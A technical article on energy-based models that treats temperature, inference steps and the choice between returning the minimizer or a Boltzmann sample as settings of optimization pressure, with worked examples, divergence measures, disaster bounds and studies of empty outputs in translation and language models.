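# Energy minimization and Boltzmann sampling as settings of optimization pressure

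## Energy functions, minimizers and samplers

An energy-based system is a machine-learning system that assigns each candidate output y a number E(y), called its energy. Lower energy means a better or more plausible candidate. A candidate can be a label for an image, a sentence, a robot's next movement or a plan of a thousand movements. The system outputs either the candidate with the lowest energy or one drawn at random, with lower-energy candidates more likely to be drawn.

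After training, operators can often change how strongly a system favours low energy by editing one number. This matters because the energy usually matches what people want only in part. Strong selection finds the candidates that score best, including those that score well by mistake, and weakening it avoids many of those mistakes but makes the system worse at the task. The two main settings in practice are the temperature, defined below, and the number of inference steps, which are the updates a system makes to a candidate at run time while the trained energy stays fixed. It is an open question whether these two numbers control optimization strength in a principled way or only correlate with it.

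### The basic objects

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard account. The system holds its input fixed, for example the pixels of a photograph, and looks for the candidate with the lowest energy, called the minimizer or argmin. The energy differs from the training loss, though newcomers often confuse the two. Training changes the energy function to lower the loss, while inference leaves the function unchanged and searches among candidates.

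Sampling needs one more ingredient, the reference distribution p0, which gives the probability of each candidate before any optimization. It might be the ordinary output of a language model, or the actions that human operators tend to take, or simply equal odds for everything. The Boltzmann distribution reweights it by energy:

p_T(y) = p0(y) exp(−E(y)/T) / Z

T is the temperature, a positive number, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all candidates, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Many texts write β for 1/T and leave out p0, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference distribution. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) keeps p0 in the formula and calls the result a residual energy-based model.

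Under this formula, if two candidates start out equally likely and their energies differ by T, the one with lower energy becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. A gap of 2T makes it about 7.4 times as likely.

In this example, five answers start out equally likely and have energies 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The table gives the percentage chance of producing each one.

| Setting | E = 0 | E = 1 | E = 2 | E = 3 | E = 10 |
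|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| T = 5 | 32 | 26 | 21 | 17 | 4 |
| T = 1 | 64 | 24 | 9 | 3 | under 0.01 |
| T = 0.5 | 86 | 12 | 2 | 0.2 | almost nothing |
| Minimizer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As T falls towards zero, the samples converge on the minimizer, and as T grows, they approach the reference distribution. Adding 7 to every energy would change nothing in the table. Doubling every energy would have the same effect as halving T, since only the ratio E/T enters the formula.

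The reference distribution affects the sampler's output but hardly changes the minimizer's. Suppose the first answer has a reference probability of 1 per cent and the other four share the rest equally. At T = 1 the sampler now returns the first answer about 7 per cent of the time and the second about 62 per cent. The minimizer still returns the first answer every time, and would do so even if that answer's reference probability were one in a billion.

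Anyone can compute all this by hand for five candidates, but nobody can list all possible images or English sentences, let alone sum over them to get Z. Minimizers never need Z, and samplers can avoid computing it because it cancels when they compare two candidates, so energy differences are enough. LeCun and colleagues warn that real inference procedures often return an approximate result, which may not be the global minimum. Samplers may similarly stop before their output has the right distribution. A deployed system therefore usually matches neither of the two ideal cases in the table's bottom rows.

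### Likelihood energies and cost energies

Energies come from two quite different places, and the temperature means something different in each.

A likelihood energy is fitted to data by maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the energy so that the Boltzmann distribution at T = 1 gives the observed data as high a probability as possible. Dai and Du derive the training update, which lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples from the current model. A low-energy example is therefore typical of the data, but not necessarily good. If the fit is perfect, sampling at T = 1 reproduces the data distribution, which makes T = 1 a natural baseline for other temperatures. With a flat reference distribution, sampling at T = 0.5 squares the data's odds, so an answer that was twice as common as another in the data becomes four times as common in the output.

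*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) points out that unrestrained maximum likelihood favours an infinitely deep and narrow canyon of low energy around the data. Practitioners counter this with penalties or priors, and sampling at T = 1 then reproduces the restrained model, which only approximates the data.

A cost energy expresses a task through a quantity such as travel time, distance from a goal, a penalty for collisions or a learned score of quality. It has no natural temperature. For example, two routes might differ by six seconds and be equally likely before energy is taken into account. If the energy is travel time in minutes, the gap is 0.1, and at T = 1 the system picks the faster route about 52 per cent of the time. If the energy is travel time in seconds, the gap is 6 and the figure rises to 99.8 per cent, although the task and the temperature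 are the same.

Learned energies can be arbitrary in this way too. A common training method only requires the right answer to have lower energy than a wrong one by some margin, which an engineer chooses. At T = 1, a margin of 1 makes the right answer at least about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one, and a margin of 10 makes it at least about 22,000 times as likely. Dai and Du advise treating energies trained this way, or by regression, as objectives and not as log-probabilities. LeCun and colleagues had already called energies uncalibrated, meaning their units are arbitrary, and described β as an arbitrary positive constant.

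The 2006 tutorial also notes that for a decision such as steering a robot, the correct answer only needs to have the lowest energy, and how much higher the others are doesn't matter. Ranking the answers takes more training than picking the best one, and turning energies into probabilities takes more still. A Boltzmann sampler depends on the sizes of all the energy differences between answers. So a designer who samples at T = 1 from an energy trained only to have its minimum in the right place, because sampling seems more cautious, relies on differences that training may never have made meaningful.

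Some systems mix the two kinds. When developers fine-tune a language model against a reward r, they often add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. As Dai and Du note, the ideal result has the residual form above, with the pretrained model as p0, −r as the energy, and the strength of the penalty as T. The reference distribution comes from data and the energy comes from a task, and the temperature has to convert between them.

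### Systems that optimize an energy at run time

Most neural networks compute their answer in a fixed number of operations. In an objective-driven architecture the system instead searches, at run time, for the output or action with low energy. The best-known proposal is that of LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that describes a design for an autonomous agent. Its planning cycle runs as follows:

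1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model, which is a learned simulator, predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module computes an energy for each predicted state and adds them up.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, by following the gradient of the energy or by some other search, and the system repeats the prediction and scoring as needed.
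6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from what it then observes.

Control engineers have used this scheme for decades under the name of model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the world model is learned, and so is much of the cost. The cost has a hard-wired part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable critic that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. Each part is a weighted sum of terms, and a configurator module resets the weights from task to task. Doubling all the weights has the same effect on a sampler as halving the temperature T, so a sampler tuned for one task could apply much more optimization pressure on the next even if T stays the same.

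LeCun also uses minimization to handle uncertainty. A latent variable z represents whatever the observations leave open, such as whether a car at a fork will turn left or right, and the energy of an outcome is the minimum over z. He calls this a zero-temperature free energy. *Training latent variable Energy-Based Models (EBMs)*, a set of course notes by Canziani, describes the full range of temperatures, from cold, which takes the minimum over z, to hot, which takes the average. The minimum is reasonable for judging whether a video clip is a plausible continuation, because one good explanation is enough. It would be reckless for scoring driving plans, because each plan would be scored as if the other drivers behaved in the most favourable way.

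LeCun also describes a fast mode, in which a policy network produces an action in a single pass, and proposes training that network to imitate the results of planning. Any optimization pressure the planner applied then carries over to the policy network. Because this network does no search, reducing search at run time would no longer remove that pressure.

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes simpler systems that work. Each uses a network trained to take a context and a candidate prediction and return an energy. To predict the next word, the system starts with a random guess at the probabilities of all possible words and adjusts it step by step to lower the energy, until the energy stops falling. The paper applies the same method to images. The energy serves as a learned verifier, and the system generates an answer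 by improving its score with that verifier.

### Why anyone wants a dial

LeCun argues that designing an objective is simpler and more robust than programming a complete behaviour, because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. This seems right, but the same flexibility lets the search reach candidates that the designer never considered, and the energy assigned to them may be wrong.

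A proxy energy stands in for what people want but agrees with it only in part. In the architecture above, errors can arise because the perception module represents the scene incorrectly, the world model predicts a state that would not follow, the critic gives a wrong estimate for a state that was not in its training data, or the hard-wired terms leave out something that matters. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* focuses its criticism on the hard-wired terms.

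Training can also leave wrong answers with low energy. Contrastive methods choose specific wrong answers and raise the energy only there, and LeCun observes that the number needed may grow exponentially with the dimension of the space. LeCun and colleagues call the wrong answer with the lowest energy the "most offending incorrect answer". Training is meant to raise its energy, but if training misses it and its energy is lower than that of every right answer, the minimizer returns it every time.

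The mechanism is ordinary selection. We can write the energy as the true objective plus an error. Choosing the lowest energy then favours candidates with a low true objective, but also candidates with a large negative error. Stronger selection makes the outcome depend more on the few candidates with the lowest energies and less on how accurate the energy is on average.

In the five-answer example, suppose the energies of the last four answers equal their true costs, but the first answer, with energy 0, has a true cost of 8. Drawing from the reference distribution gives an average true cost of 4.8. Sampling at T = 5 lowers it to about 4.1, but at T = 1 it rises to 5.7, and the minimizer always picks the first answer, for a true cost of 8. Across these four cases the average proxy energy falls from 3.2 to 1.6 to 0.5 to 0, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.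 Over-optimization is the range of pressure in which the proxy keeps improving while the true objective gets worse.

T = 5 is a good setting here only because of the mistake's location and size. If the first answer's true energy had been 0, the minimizer would have been the right choice, and any temperature above zero would have lowered average quality.

Gladstone and colleagues partly address such worries. They argue that searching against a separate verifier leads to adversarial dynamics between generator and verifier, and report that joining the two in one model resolves this problem. Joining them may well remove a mismatch between two networks, but the joined model still moves towards whatever has low energy, so any mismatch between the energy and what people want remains.

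### The choices in order

Setting up such a system requires the following decisions, roughly in this order, because the earlier ones determine what the later ones mean.

1. What the energy represents: a fit to data or a statement of a task, in which units, and where it is most likely to be wrong.
2. Which reference distribution to use. A sampler never produces a candidate to which p0 gives zero probability, so much of the safety of sampling depends on this choice.
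3. How to measure the departure from the reference distribution, for instance by KL divergence or by the largest factor by which any output becomes more likely.
4. Whether to return the minimum or a sample.
5. For a sample, the temperature.
6. The search procedure and its number of steps. Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, yields a Boltzmann sample only in the long run.
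7. Whether a different rule would serve better, such as a quantilizer, which samples from the best-ranked fraction of the reference distribution and takes no account of the size of the energy gaps.
8. For plans of many steps, whether the limit on pressure applies to each step or to the plan as a whole.
9. How to test the result against something other than the energy itself.

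## Measuring how hard a system optimizes

A setting such as a temperature of 0.5 or a budget of 200 steps is not enough alone to show how hard a system optimizes. Its effect also depends on the energy, the reference distribution and the search procedure, so comparing two systems requires a measure of their outputs.

Theoretical papers often assume a single abstract parameter instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) interprets its parameter λ as optimization pressure, with lower pressure keeping the result closer to a base distribution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives its optimizer a power k. At k = 0 the output follows the initial distribution, and as k grows it concentrates on the states the agent values most. The paper notes that probability can be concentrated in more than one way. Two systems can agree at both ends of such a scale and still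 differ a great deal at moderate settings.

### Mean energy and rank

The simplest measure is the mean energy of the outputs. It is easy to compute, but its units are arbitrary and it doesn't measure how unusual the outputs are. When the energy falls from 3 to 2, the lower value might occur in one of every two draws from the reference distribution, or in one of every million.

Rank avoids the units. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post by a writer on AI risk, proposed measuring how small a target the system hits:

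bits(y) = log2( 1 / share of the reference distribution with energy E(y) or lower )

An output scores 10 bits if only one in 1,024 draws from the reference distribution is as good or better. The energy provides the ordering of outcomes that the calculation needs, and the reference distribution provides the measure over them. If energies vary continuously, an unoptimized draw scores 1.44 bits on average rather than zero, because some draws are good by luck.

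Readers of the post objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials and the time they take. Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on the searcher, since a problem that one method cannot solve may be trivial for another. A later commenter distinguished power, which shows in the outcome, from effort, which is the resources the search uses. The number of inference steps measures effort, not power, because 200 steps may achieve a lot on one energy function and almost nothing on another.

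Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI can score only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, to power its checks that the coin is gone. The score depends only on how the energy ranks outcomes, and here the energy depends only on the coin, so the score leaves out most of what would worry an onlooker.

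The post *Optimisation Measures* (2023) asked whether optimization could have a mathematical theory like Shannon's theory of information, and reported evidence against that approach. Researchers have not agreed on a single number for how hard a system optimizes. Those who work on language models mostly measure how far the whole output distribution has moved from the reference.

### Three measures of departure

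All three common measures start from the ratio w(y) = p(y)/p0(y), the factor by which the system has made y more likely.

- KL divergence is the average of log w over the system's outputs, with natural logarithms, in nats.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average of w over the system's outputs, minus 1. Equivalently, it is the average of w² over the reference distribution, minus 1.
- The maximum probability ratio is the largest value of w anywhere.

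They differ in how much they count rare, extreme increases. If an output becomes a million times more likely, it contributes 13.8 to the average in KL and a million to the average in chi-squared. The maximum ratio takes the most extreme case whatever its probability. They obey a fixed order:

KL ≤ log(1 + chi-squared) ≤ log(maximum ratio)

So a limit on the maximum ratio also limits the other two, while a limit on KL alone guarantees neither of them.

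In the earlier five-answer example with equal reference probabilities, sampling at T = 1 gives a KL of 0.66, a chi-squared of 1.40 and a maximum ratio of 3.2. The minimizer gives 1.61, 4 and 5. If a system always returns the same candidate y, all three measures depend only on that candidate's reference probability p0(y). The KL is log(1/p0(y)) and the maximum ratio is 1/p0(y), so a minimizer whose answer has a reference probability of one in a billion has a KL of 20.7 nats. When candidates are continuous, as joint angles are, any single point has reference probability zero, so all three measures are infinite for a system that always returns the same point.

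None of the three uses the energy. A faulty sampler that keeps returning the same mediocre sentence can have a high KL divergence without any improvement, so the divergence should be interpreted alongside the mean energy.

Chi-squared has a direct link to errors in the energy. Let e(y) be the error of the proxy at y. Its average over the system's outputs equals the average of w(y)e(y) over the reference distribution, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

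average error over outputs ≤ √(1 + chi-squared) × root-mean-square error under the reference

With a chi-squared of 99, selection can multiply the typical error at most tenfold. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use this product as one term in a bound on how much true reward a selection rule loses. (Reward is energy with the sign reversed.)

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound that involves the same quantity. It compares selection algorithms with a better distribution that the designer would like to match. That distribution's average ratio to the reference, called coverage, equals 1 + chi-squared. For any selection algorithm, there are cases in which it falls short of this target by at least a quarter of √coverage times the proxy's root-mean-square error. At a coverage of 100, the shortfall in those cases is at least 2.5 times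 the root-mean-square error. The bound applies to the worst proxy with a given average error, and the paper cautions that its error measure may make its bounds conservative.

The KL is also easier to estimate than the maximum ratio. If an engineer can compute each output's probability under both distributions, averaging log w over a batch of outputs estimates the KL. Sampling cannot establish the maximum ratio, because the samples may miss the output where the ratio is largest. A trustworthy figure has to be derived from how the selection rule works.

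### Three rules on the same energies

Suppose the energies of reference draws follow a standard normal distribution. The table compares three ways of selecting from these draws. The temperature in the last row is set so that the last and first rows have the same KL divergence.

| Rule | Mean energy | Average rank, bits | KL | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice from the best 1% | −2.67 | 8.1 | 4.61 | 99 | 100 |
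| Best-of-100 | −2.51 | 7.5 | 3.62 | 49 | 100 |
| Boltzmann sampling, T = 0.33 | −3.03 | 10.4 | 4.61 | 9,999 | no maximum |

In the first row, every candidate in the best 1 per cent becomes 100 times as likely and the others become impossible, so the KL is log 100 and the chi-squared is 100 − 1.

Boltzmann sampling from a normal distribution of energies moves its mean to −1/T and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL is 1/(2T²) and the chi-squared is exp(1/T²) − 1. Because w grows exponentially as the energy falls, and a normal distribution has no lowest energy, w has no maximum. If the energy is cut off at −5, the maximum of w is still about 39,000.

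For best-of-N, we can replace each candidate's energy by v, the share of the reference distribution with higher energy. If energies vary continuously, v is uniform between 0 and 1 for a reference draw, and the best draw has the largest v. All N draws fall below v with probability v^N, so the density of the winner is

w(v) = N v^(N−1)

This density is also the probability ratio, because the reference density of v is 1. The KL is the average of log N + (N − 1) log v over winners. The average of log v for the winner is −1/N, and therefore

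KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Squaring w and integrating gives N²/(2N − 1), so the chi-squared divergence is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). The maximum ratio is N, approached as v nears 1. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 adds 4.6 nats to the KL but multiplies the maximum ratio by 100. A slowly rising KL can therefore accompany a very large change in how much the system can raise the probability of rare outputs.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves these formulas differently, using the order statistics of exponential variables, and extends them to other divergences. For discrete outputs, the formulas are only upper bounds. Many papers had treated the KL formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) refuted this with an example of two equally likely outcomes, one better than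 the other. For any N, the system can at most return the better outcome every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, whereas the formula gives 5.91 at N = 1,000.

The formula is accurate when repeated draws are unlikely. Beirami and colleagues require N² times the probability of the most likely output to be far below 1. Long free-form answers often meet this condition, but multiple-choice answers do not. On a short-answer task, a plot that takes its KL axis from the formula can show KL still rising after the true KL has levelled off. The paper proposes an estimator based on the reference probability of the selected output and conjectures, without proof, that the estimator's average is never below the true KL.

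Mroueh also gives a ceiling on improvement. If the tails of the score under the reference are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can improve the mean by more than √(2σ² × KL). For a KL of 4.61 and σ = 1, the ceiling is 3.03, which Boltzmann sampling reaches in the table. Choosing from the best 1 per cent reaches only 2.67. Best-of-100 has a lower KL, and reaches 2.51 against a ceiling of 2.69. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) state the general result that varying the temperature traces out the best available trade-off between mean reward and KL.

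Using this to argue for Boltzmann sampling, as is sometimes done, assumes that KL is the right measure of optimization pressure. If the limit is instead that no candidate can receive more than 100 times its reference probability, choosing uniformly among the best 1 per cent gives the lowest mean energy, because it gives the best candidates the full amount allowed. With a chi-squared penalty, as Hsu and colleagues explain, the best rule makes a candidate's weight grow linearly with its reward, not exponentially. Dai and Du derive the general result that the choice of divergence determines the form of the distribution, and only KL makes it exponential. Hsu and colleagues also report an argument from earlier work that KL penalties can be too weak to reliably prevent over-optimization. They use the Tsallis family of divergences, which runs continuously from KL to chi-squared.

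### What a budget allows for a rare disaster

Suppose a set of disastrous outputs has a reference probability ε of one in a million. A designer caps the system's KL divergence, chi-squared divergence or maximum ratio at its value in the first row of the table above. We want to know how large the set's new probability, x, could become.

For a maximum ratio R the answer is immediate, because no output becomes more than R times as likely:

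x ≤ Rε

For the other two, we sort all outputs into disasters and everything else. Merging outputs in this way can only reduce a KL or chi-squared divergence, so the divergence between the two-way distributions must also be within the limit. For a chi-squared limit C this means (x − ε)² / (ε(1 − ε)) ≤ C, and so

x ≤ ε + √(Cε(1 − ε))

For a KL limit K the condition is

x log(x/ε) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K

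This has no closed-form solution for x, but it is quick to solve numerically. A slightly looser bound is easy to compute by hand: x ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/ε).

| Limit | Disaster at one in a million | Disaster at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 4.61 | 38% | 25% |
| Chi-squared of 99 | 1% | 0.03% |
| Maximum ratio of 100 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

The second column may matter more. Making the disaster a thousand times rarer under the reference reduces the maximum-ratio limit a thousandfold and the chi-squared limit about thirtyfold, but it lowers the KL limit only from 38 to 25 per cent. A team that makes dangerous behaviour much rarer in its reference model therefore gets little of that benefit if it relies on a KL limit alone. The guarantee for quantilizers is based on the maximum-ratio limit.

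These figures are worst-case bounds, not forecasts. A system reaches 38 per cent only if it uses its whole KL allowance to make the disaster more likely. A Boltzmann sampler does this if every output has the same energy except the disastrous ones, which are 13.3T lower. With the normally distributed energies used earlier, the sampler at T = 0.33 spreads its KL over all the low-energy candidates, so even if the disasters are exactly the lowest-energy millionth, their probability rises only to about 4.3 per cent. If the disaster is unrelated to the energy, its probability stays at one in a million under all three rules.

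A measured KL of 4.61 is therefore compatible with disaster a third of the time, but is no reason to expect it. Much depends on whether the errors in the energy favour the disastrous outputs, which KL doesn't measure. All three limits also depend on ε, and confirming a one-in-a-million probability by sampling requires several million draws from the reference.

### What each rule depends on

A designer can describe the same task with a different energy scale, reference distribution or set of coordinates. Such changes affect the rules differently. In the table, a monotone rescaling is any change to the energy that keeps the candidates in the same order, such as squaring positive energies.

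| Rule | Monotone rescaling of the energy | New reference distribution | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizer | No change | No change while the candidate remains available | No change |
| Best-of-N, or choice from the best fraction | No change | Output changes | No change if the reference is converted too |
| Boltzmann sampling | Output changes, unless the rescaling only adds a constant | Output changes | No change if the reference is converted too |

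A flat reference distribution depends on the coordinates used to describe the options. For example, a planner might choose a robot's speed between 1 and 10 metres per second. If every speed is equally likely, the chance of exceeding 5.5 is 50 per cent. If the programmer instead uses time per metre and makes every time equally likely, the chance falls to 9 per cent. Leaving p0 out of the Boltzmann formula implicitly assumes a flat reference in whatever coordinates the program uses. The exact minimizer is the same speed in either set of coordinates.

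We can rescale the energies in the five-answer example by squaring them, so that 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 become 0, 1, 4, 9 and 100. The minimizer and best-of-N behave as before. At T = 1, the Boltzmann sampler returns the first answer 72 per cent of the time instead of 64, and the third about 1 per cent instead of 9.

Rescaling the energies can also change how the sampler treats extreme cases. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, convert scores to ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we apply Boltzmann sampling to these ranks and again choose the temperature to give a KL of 4.61, the maximum ratio is about 272 and the chi-squared is about 135. With normally distributed energies, the ratio has no maximum and the chi-squared is 9,999, even though only the spacing of the energies differs. Khalaf and colleagues also give a simple approximation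 to the rank-based sampler, which draws N from a Poisson distribution, adds one so that there is always a candidate, and returns the best of that many. For the same mean score, the approximation's KL is at most 0.007 nats higher.

The reference distribution p0 should also be kept separate from the energy. Dai and Du show that a designer can move log p0 into the energy without changing the distribution, but this holds only at T = 1. Suppose two answers have equal task energies and reference probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. If p0 stays outside the energy, a Boltzmann sampler returns them 80 to 20 at every temperature. If p0 is part of the energy, lowering T to 0.5 sharpens the reference too, and the split becomes 94 to 6. Wang and colleagues control the two effects separately by raising the reference probabilities to a power α. At α = 0 the reference has no influence, and a very large α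 selects the most likely output under the reference model. When an engineer reports lowering a language model's "temperature", it is worth asking whether this strengthened the effect of the task energy, the reference, or both.

The drawback of insensitivity to scale is that the minimizer and selection by rank apply full pressure even when the energy differences are trivial. If all the energies lie within 0.01T of one another, a Boltzmann sampler makes no output more than about 1 per cent likelier than it was under the reference, while best-of-100 still moves 3.62 nats from the reference, even though the differences may be noise. Recalibrating the energies doesn't help if it keeps the candidates in the same order, because a wrongly top-ranked answer stays on top however accurate the numbers become.

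## Choosing between the minimum and a sample

A minimizer returns the same candidate every time it runs on the same input, apart from ties, while a Boltzmann sampler's output varies from run to run. As with the KL penalty in fine-tuning, the sampler's output distribution q is the one that minimizes

average energy under q + T × KL divergence of q from p0

Dai and Du derive this for T = 1 and a flat reference, where the KL term becomes a bonus for spread-out outputs. At T = 0 the KL term vanishes, and the best q puts all its probability on the lowest-energy answer. In the five-answer example at T = 1, the sampler scores 1.17 on this sum, the minimizer 1.61 and the reference distribution 3.2. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether staying near the reference distribution is worth some extra energy.

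### Where the minimum is the right answer

Suppose a model fitted to data gives three answers to a question accurate probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. The minimizer, which is the most probable answer, is right 40 per cent of the time. A single sample is right only 34 per cent of the time, because the answer drawn has to match the true one (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34). When the probabilities are accurate and only an exactly right answer counts, a single sample is never more likely to be right than the minimizer.

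The gap can be much larger. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) describes a model trained perfectly on 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Its samples contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as 10^−100, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The most probable story has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than any misspelling.

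Minimizing also works for energies that define no probability distribution. Dai and Du require only that a minimum exists, whereas sampling requires the normalizing sum Z to be finite. For example, the energy E(y) = |y| / (1 + |y|), defined for all real y, has its minimum at y = 0. But E never exceeds 1, so exp(−E/T) never falls below exp(−1/T), and its integral over the real line is infinite at every temperature. A designer could make sampling possible by adding a reference distribution that fades out far from zero, but would then have to justify that choice.

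LeCun and colleagues argue for minimization in their 2006 tutorial mainly because a decision only requires the right answer to have the lowest energy. This helps when engineers add up separately trained energies, such as one for smooth robot paths and one for avoiding obstacles. A path that minimizes each energy also minimizes their sum, whatever their relative scales. But a sampler's output depends on those scales, and Dai and Du point out that separately trained energies have no common scale.

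Choosing the minimum assumes that the lowest-energy candidate is good. This assumption is safest when the operator can check the answer without relying on the learned energy, for example by running a proof checker on a proof or adding up the length of a route. The operator can then reject a wrong minimum before anyone acts on it.

### What sampling preserves

Sampling produces varied answers, whereas ten runs of a minimizer all produce the same answer, which doesn't help someone who wants alternative designs or a range of test cases.

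Samples can also represent uncertainty. If a model gives a 60 per cent chance that the car ahead will turn left and 40 per cent that it will turn right, a minimizer predicts a left turn every time. A hundred samples include about forty right turns, and a planner needs to allow for those. Samples represent uncertainty in this way only for likelihood energies. If the energy is a cost such as travel time, the spread of the samples reflects the chosen temperature and does not measure uncertainty.

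For safety, the most important argument for sampling is that it relies less on a single extreme value of a learned function. Suppose a million candidates are equally likely under the reference and all have energy 0, except one that training has mistakenly given an energy of −5. The minimizer always returns the mistake, while at T = 1 the sampler returns it about 0.015 per cent of the time. But if the mistaken energy is −20, the sampler returns it 99.8 per cent of the time. The sampler returns the mistake about half the time when its depth is T times the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, here 13.8T. Sampling therefore protects against rare, shallow errors but gives little protection against deep ones. It also treats a rare brilliant answer the same way as a rare mistake, so it can miss the best answer when the energy is right.

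### How the two rules part in many dimensions

With one or two adjustable numbers, a sample at a low temperature looks much like the minimizer. With a thousand it doesn't. Take the quadratic energy

E(y) = ½ (y₁² + y₂² + … + y₁₀₀₀²)

with a flat reference. The minimum is at the origin, with energy 0. Under the Boltzmann distribution each coordinate is an independent normal variable with variance T. Each therefore adds T/2 to the energy on average, with a variance of T²/2. Over 1,000 coordinates the average energy is 500T and the standard deviation is √500 × T, or about 22T. The chance of drawing a sample with even half the typical energy is below one in 10^41.

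The origin has the highest probability density, about 10^217 times that of a typical sample, but there is very little space near it. In 1,000 dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^1000, or about 10^301. Where samples fall depends on both density and volume, while the location of the minimum depends only on density. Stretching or squeezing individual coordinates doesn't change the average energy, because each coordinate still adds T/2.

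Whether this is a defect depends on what the energy represents. If lower energy means a better plan, and the plan has 1,000 adjustable numbers, the extra 500T is waste from a thousand small deviations from the best plan. At T = 1 the extra energy is 500, but for the same kind of energy in ten dimensions it would be only 5, so a temperature that worked on a small problem can be much too high on a large one.

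If the energy comes from fitting data, samples are the right choice and the minimizer is atypical. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads, give or take 15, and 1,000 heads would look like a fault. Language also involves a series of many choices, and researchers have checked what the most probable output is there.

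### The empty translation

A neural translation model gives a probability to each possible next word and to a marker that ends the sentence. The energy of a whole translation is the negative logarithm of its probability, so each added word raises the energy. Translation programs usually look for low-energy translations with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the best few after each word, so it can miss the minimum.

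Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the minimum-energy German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. Because adding words can only raise the energy, their program could safely abandon any partial translation whose energy already exceeded that of the best complete one found so far. The minimum was the empty translation for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, exact minimization scored 2.1 and beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3. Beam search did better because it missed the minimum for 57.7 per cent of the sentences.

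A larger model still gave empty minimizers for 25.8 per cent of the sentences. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many minimizers were still too short, with lengths just above the limit. Dividing the energy by the length gave sensible lengths, but exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU on a subset of sentences, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

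These results are about the translation models of 2019, and later work has changed how to interpret them. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) traced much of the trouble to two design choices. One is label smoothing, a training technique that limits the model's confidence in each correct word. In their German-to-English model, a correct word adds about 0.40 to the energy without smoothing and 0.51 with it. A correct 20-word translation therefore has an energy of about 8.0 without smoothing, below the empty translation's 8.94. With smoothing, its energy is 10.2, above the empty translation's 9.41.

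The other cause is that sentences of every length end with the same marker. Because the marker is common in the training data, the model gives it some probability even at the start of a sentence, where it never occurred. Shi and colleagues trained a model with a different end marker for each length, and the share of empty translations in a wide beam search fell from 52.5 to 2.5 per cent. So a large part of this failure came from an error in the energy, and engineers could find and fix that error.

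Yoshida and colleagues argue that better training alone can't remove the risk. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and ten bad texts make up a tiny share of the training data. A perfect model spreads its probability over all the good abstracts, so each one gets almost none. The bad texts become the most probable outputs once their total share exceeds 7.9 × 10^−30. If their share is one in a trillion, a sampler produces one once in a trillion draws, while the minimizer produces one every time. With only 20 good outputs, as for a simple sentence, the bad share would have to exceed a third.

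Their exact searches fit this account. The minimizer was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions given to LLaMA-7B, a language model not trained to follow instructions. For two versions that others had trained to answer users, the figures were 16 and 7.7 per cent. LLaMA's non-empty minimizers came mostly from factual questions with one answer, while the trained versions' empty minimizers generally came from open-ended questions. This supports minimizing when there are few right answers and sampling when there are many.

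Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable text of a fixed length, for short outputs from a translation model and a story model. When the length allowed enough words for a sentence, the results were nearly always fluent. Minimization can thus work well once a designer has excluded the bad candidates, but the designer has to know what to exclude. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on applying language models, reports that blocking empty outputs from LLaMA-7B exposed another fault. A formatting command that closes a block of computer code then made up 17.2 per cent of the minimizers.

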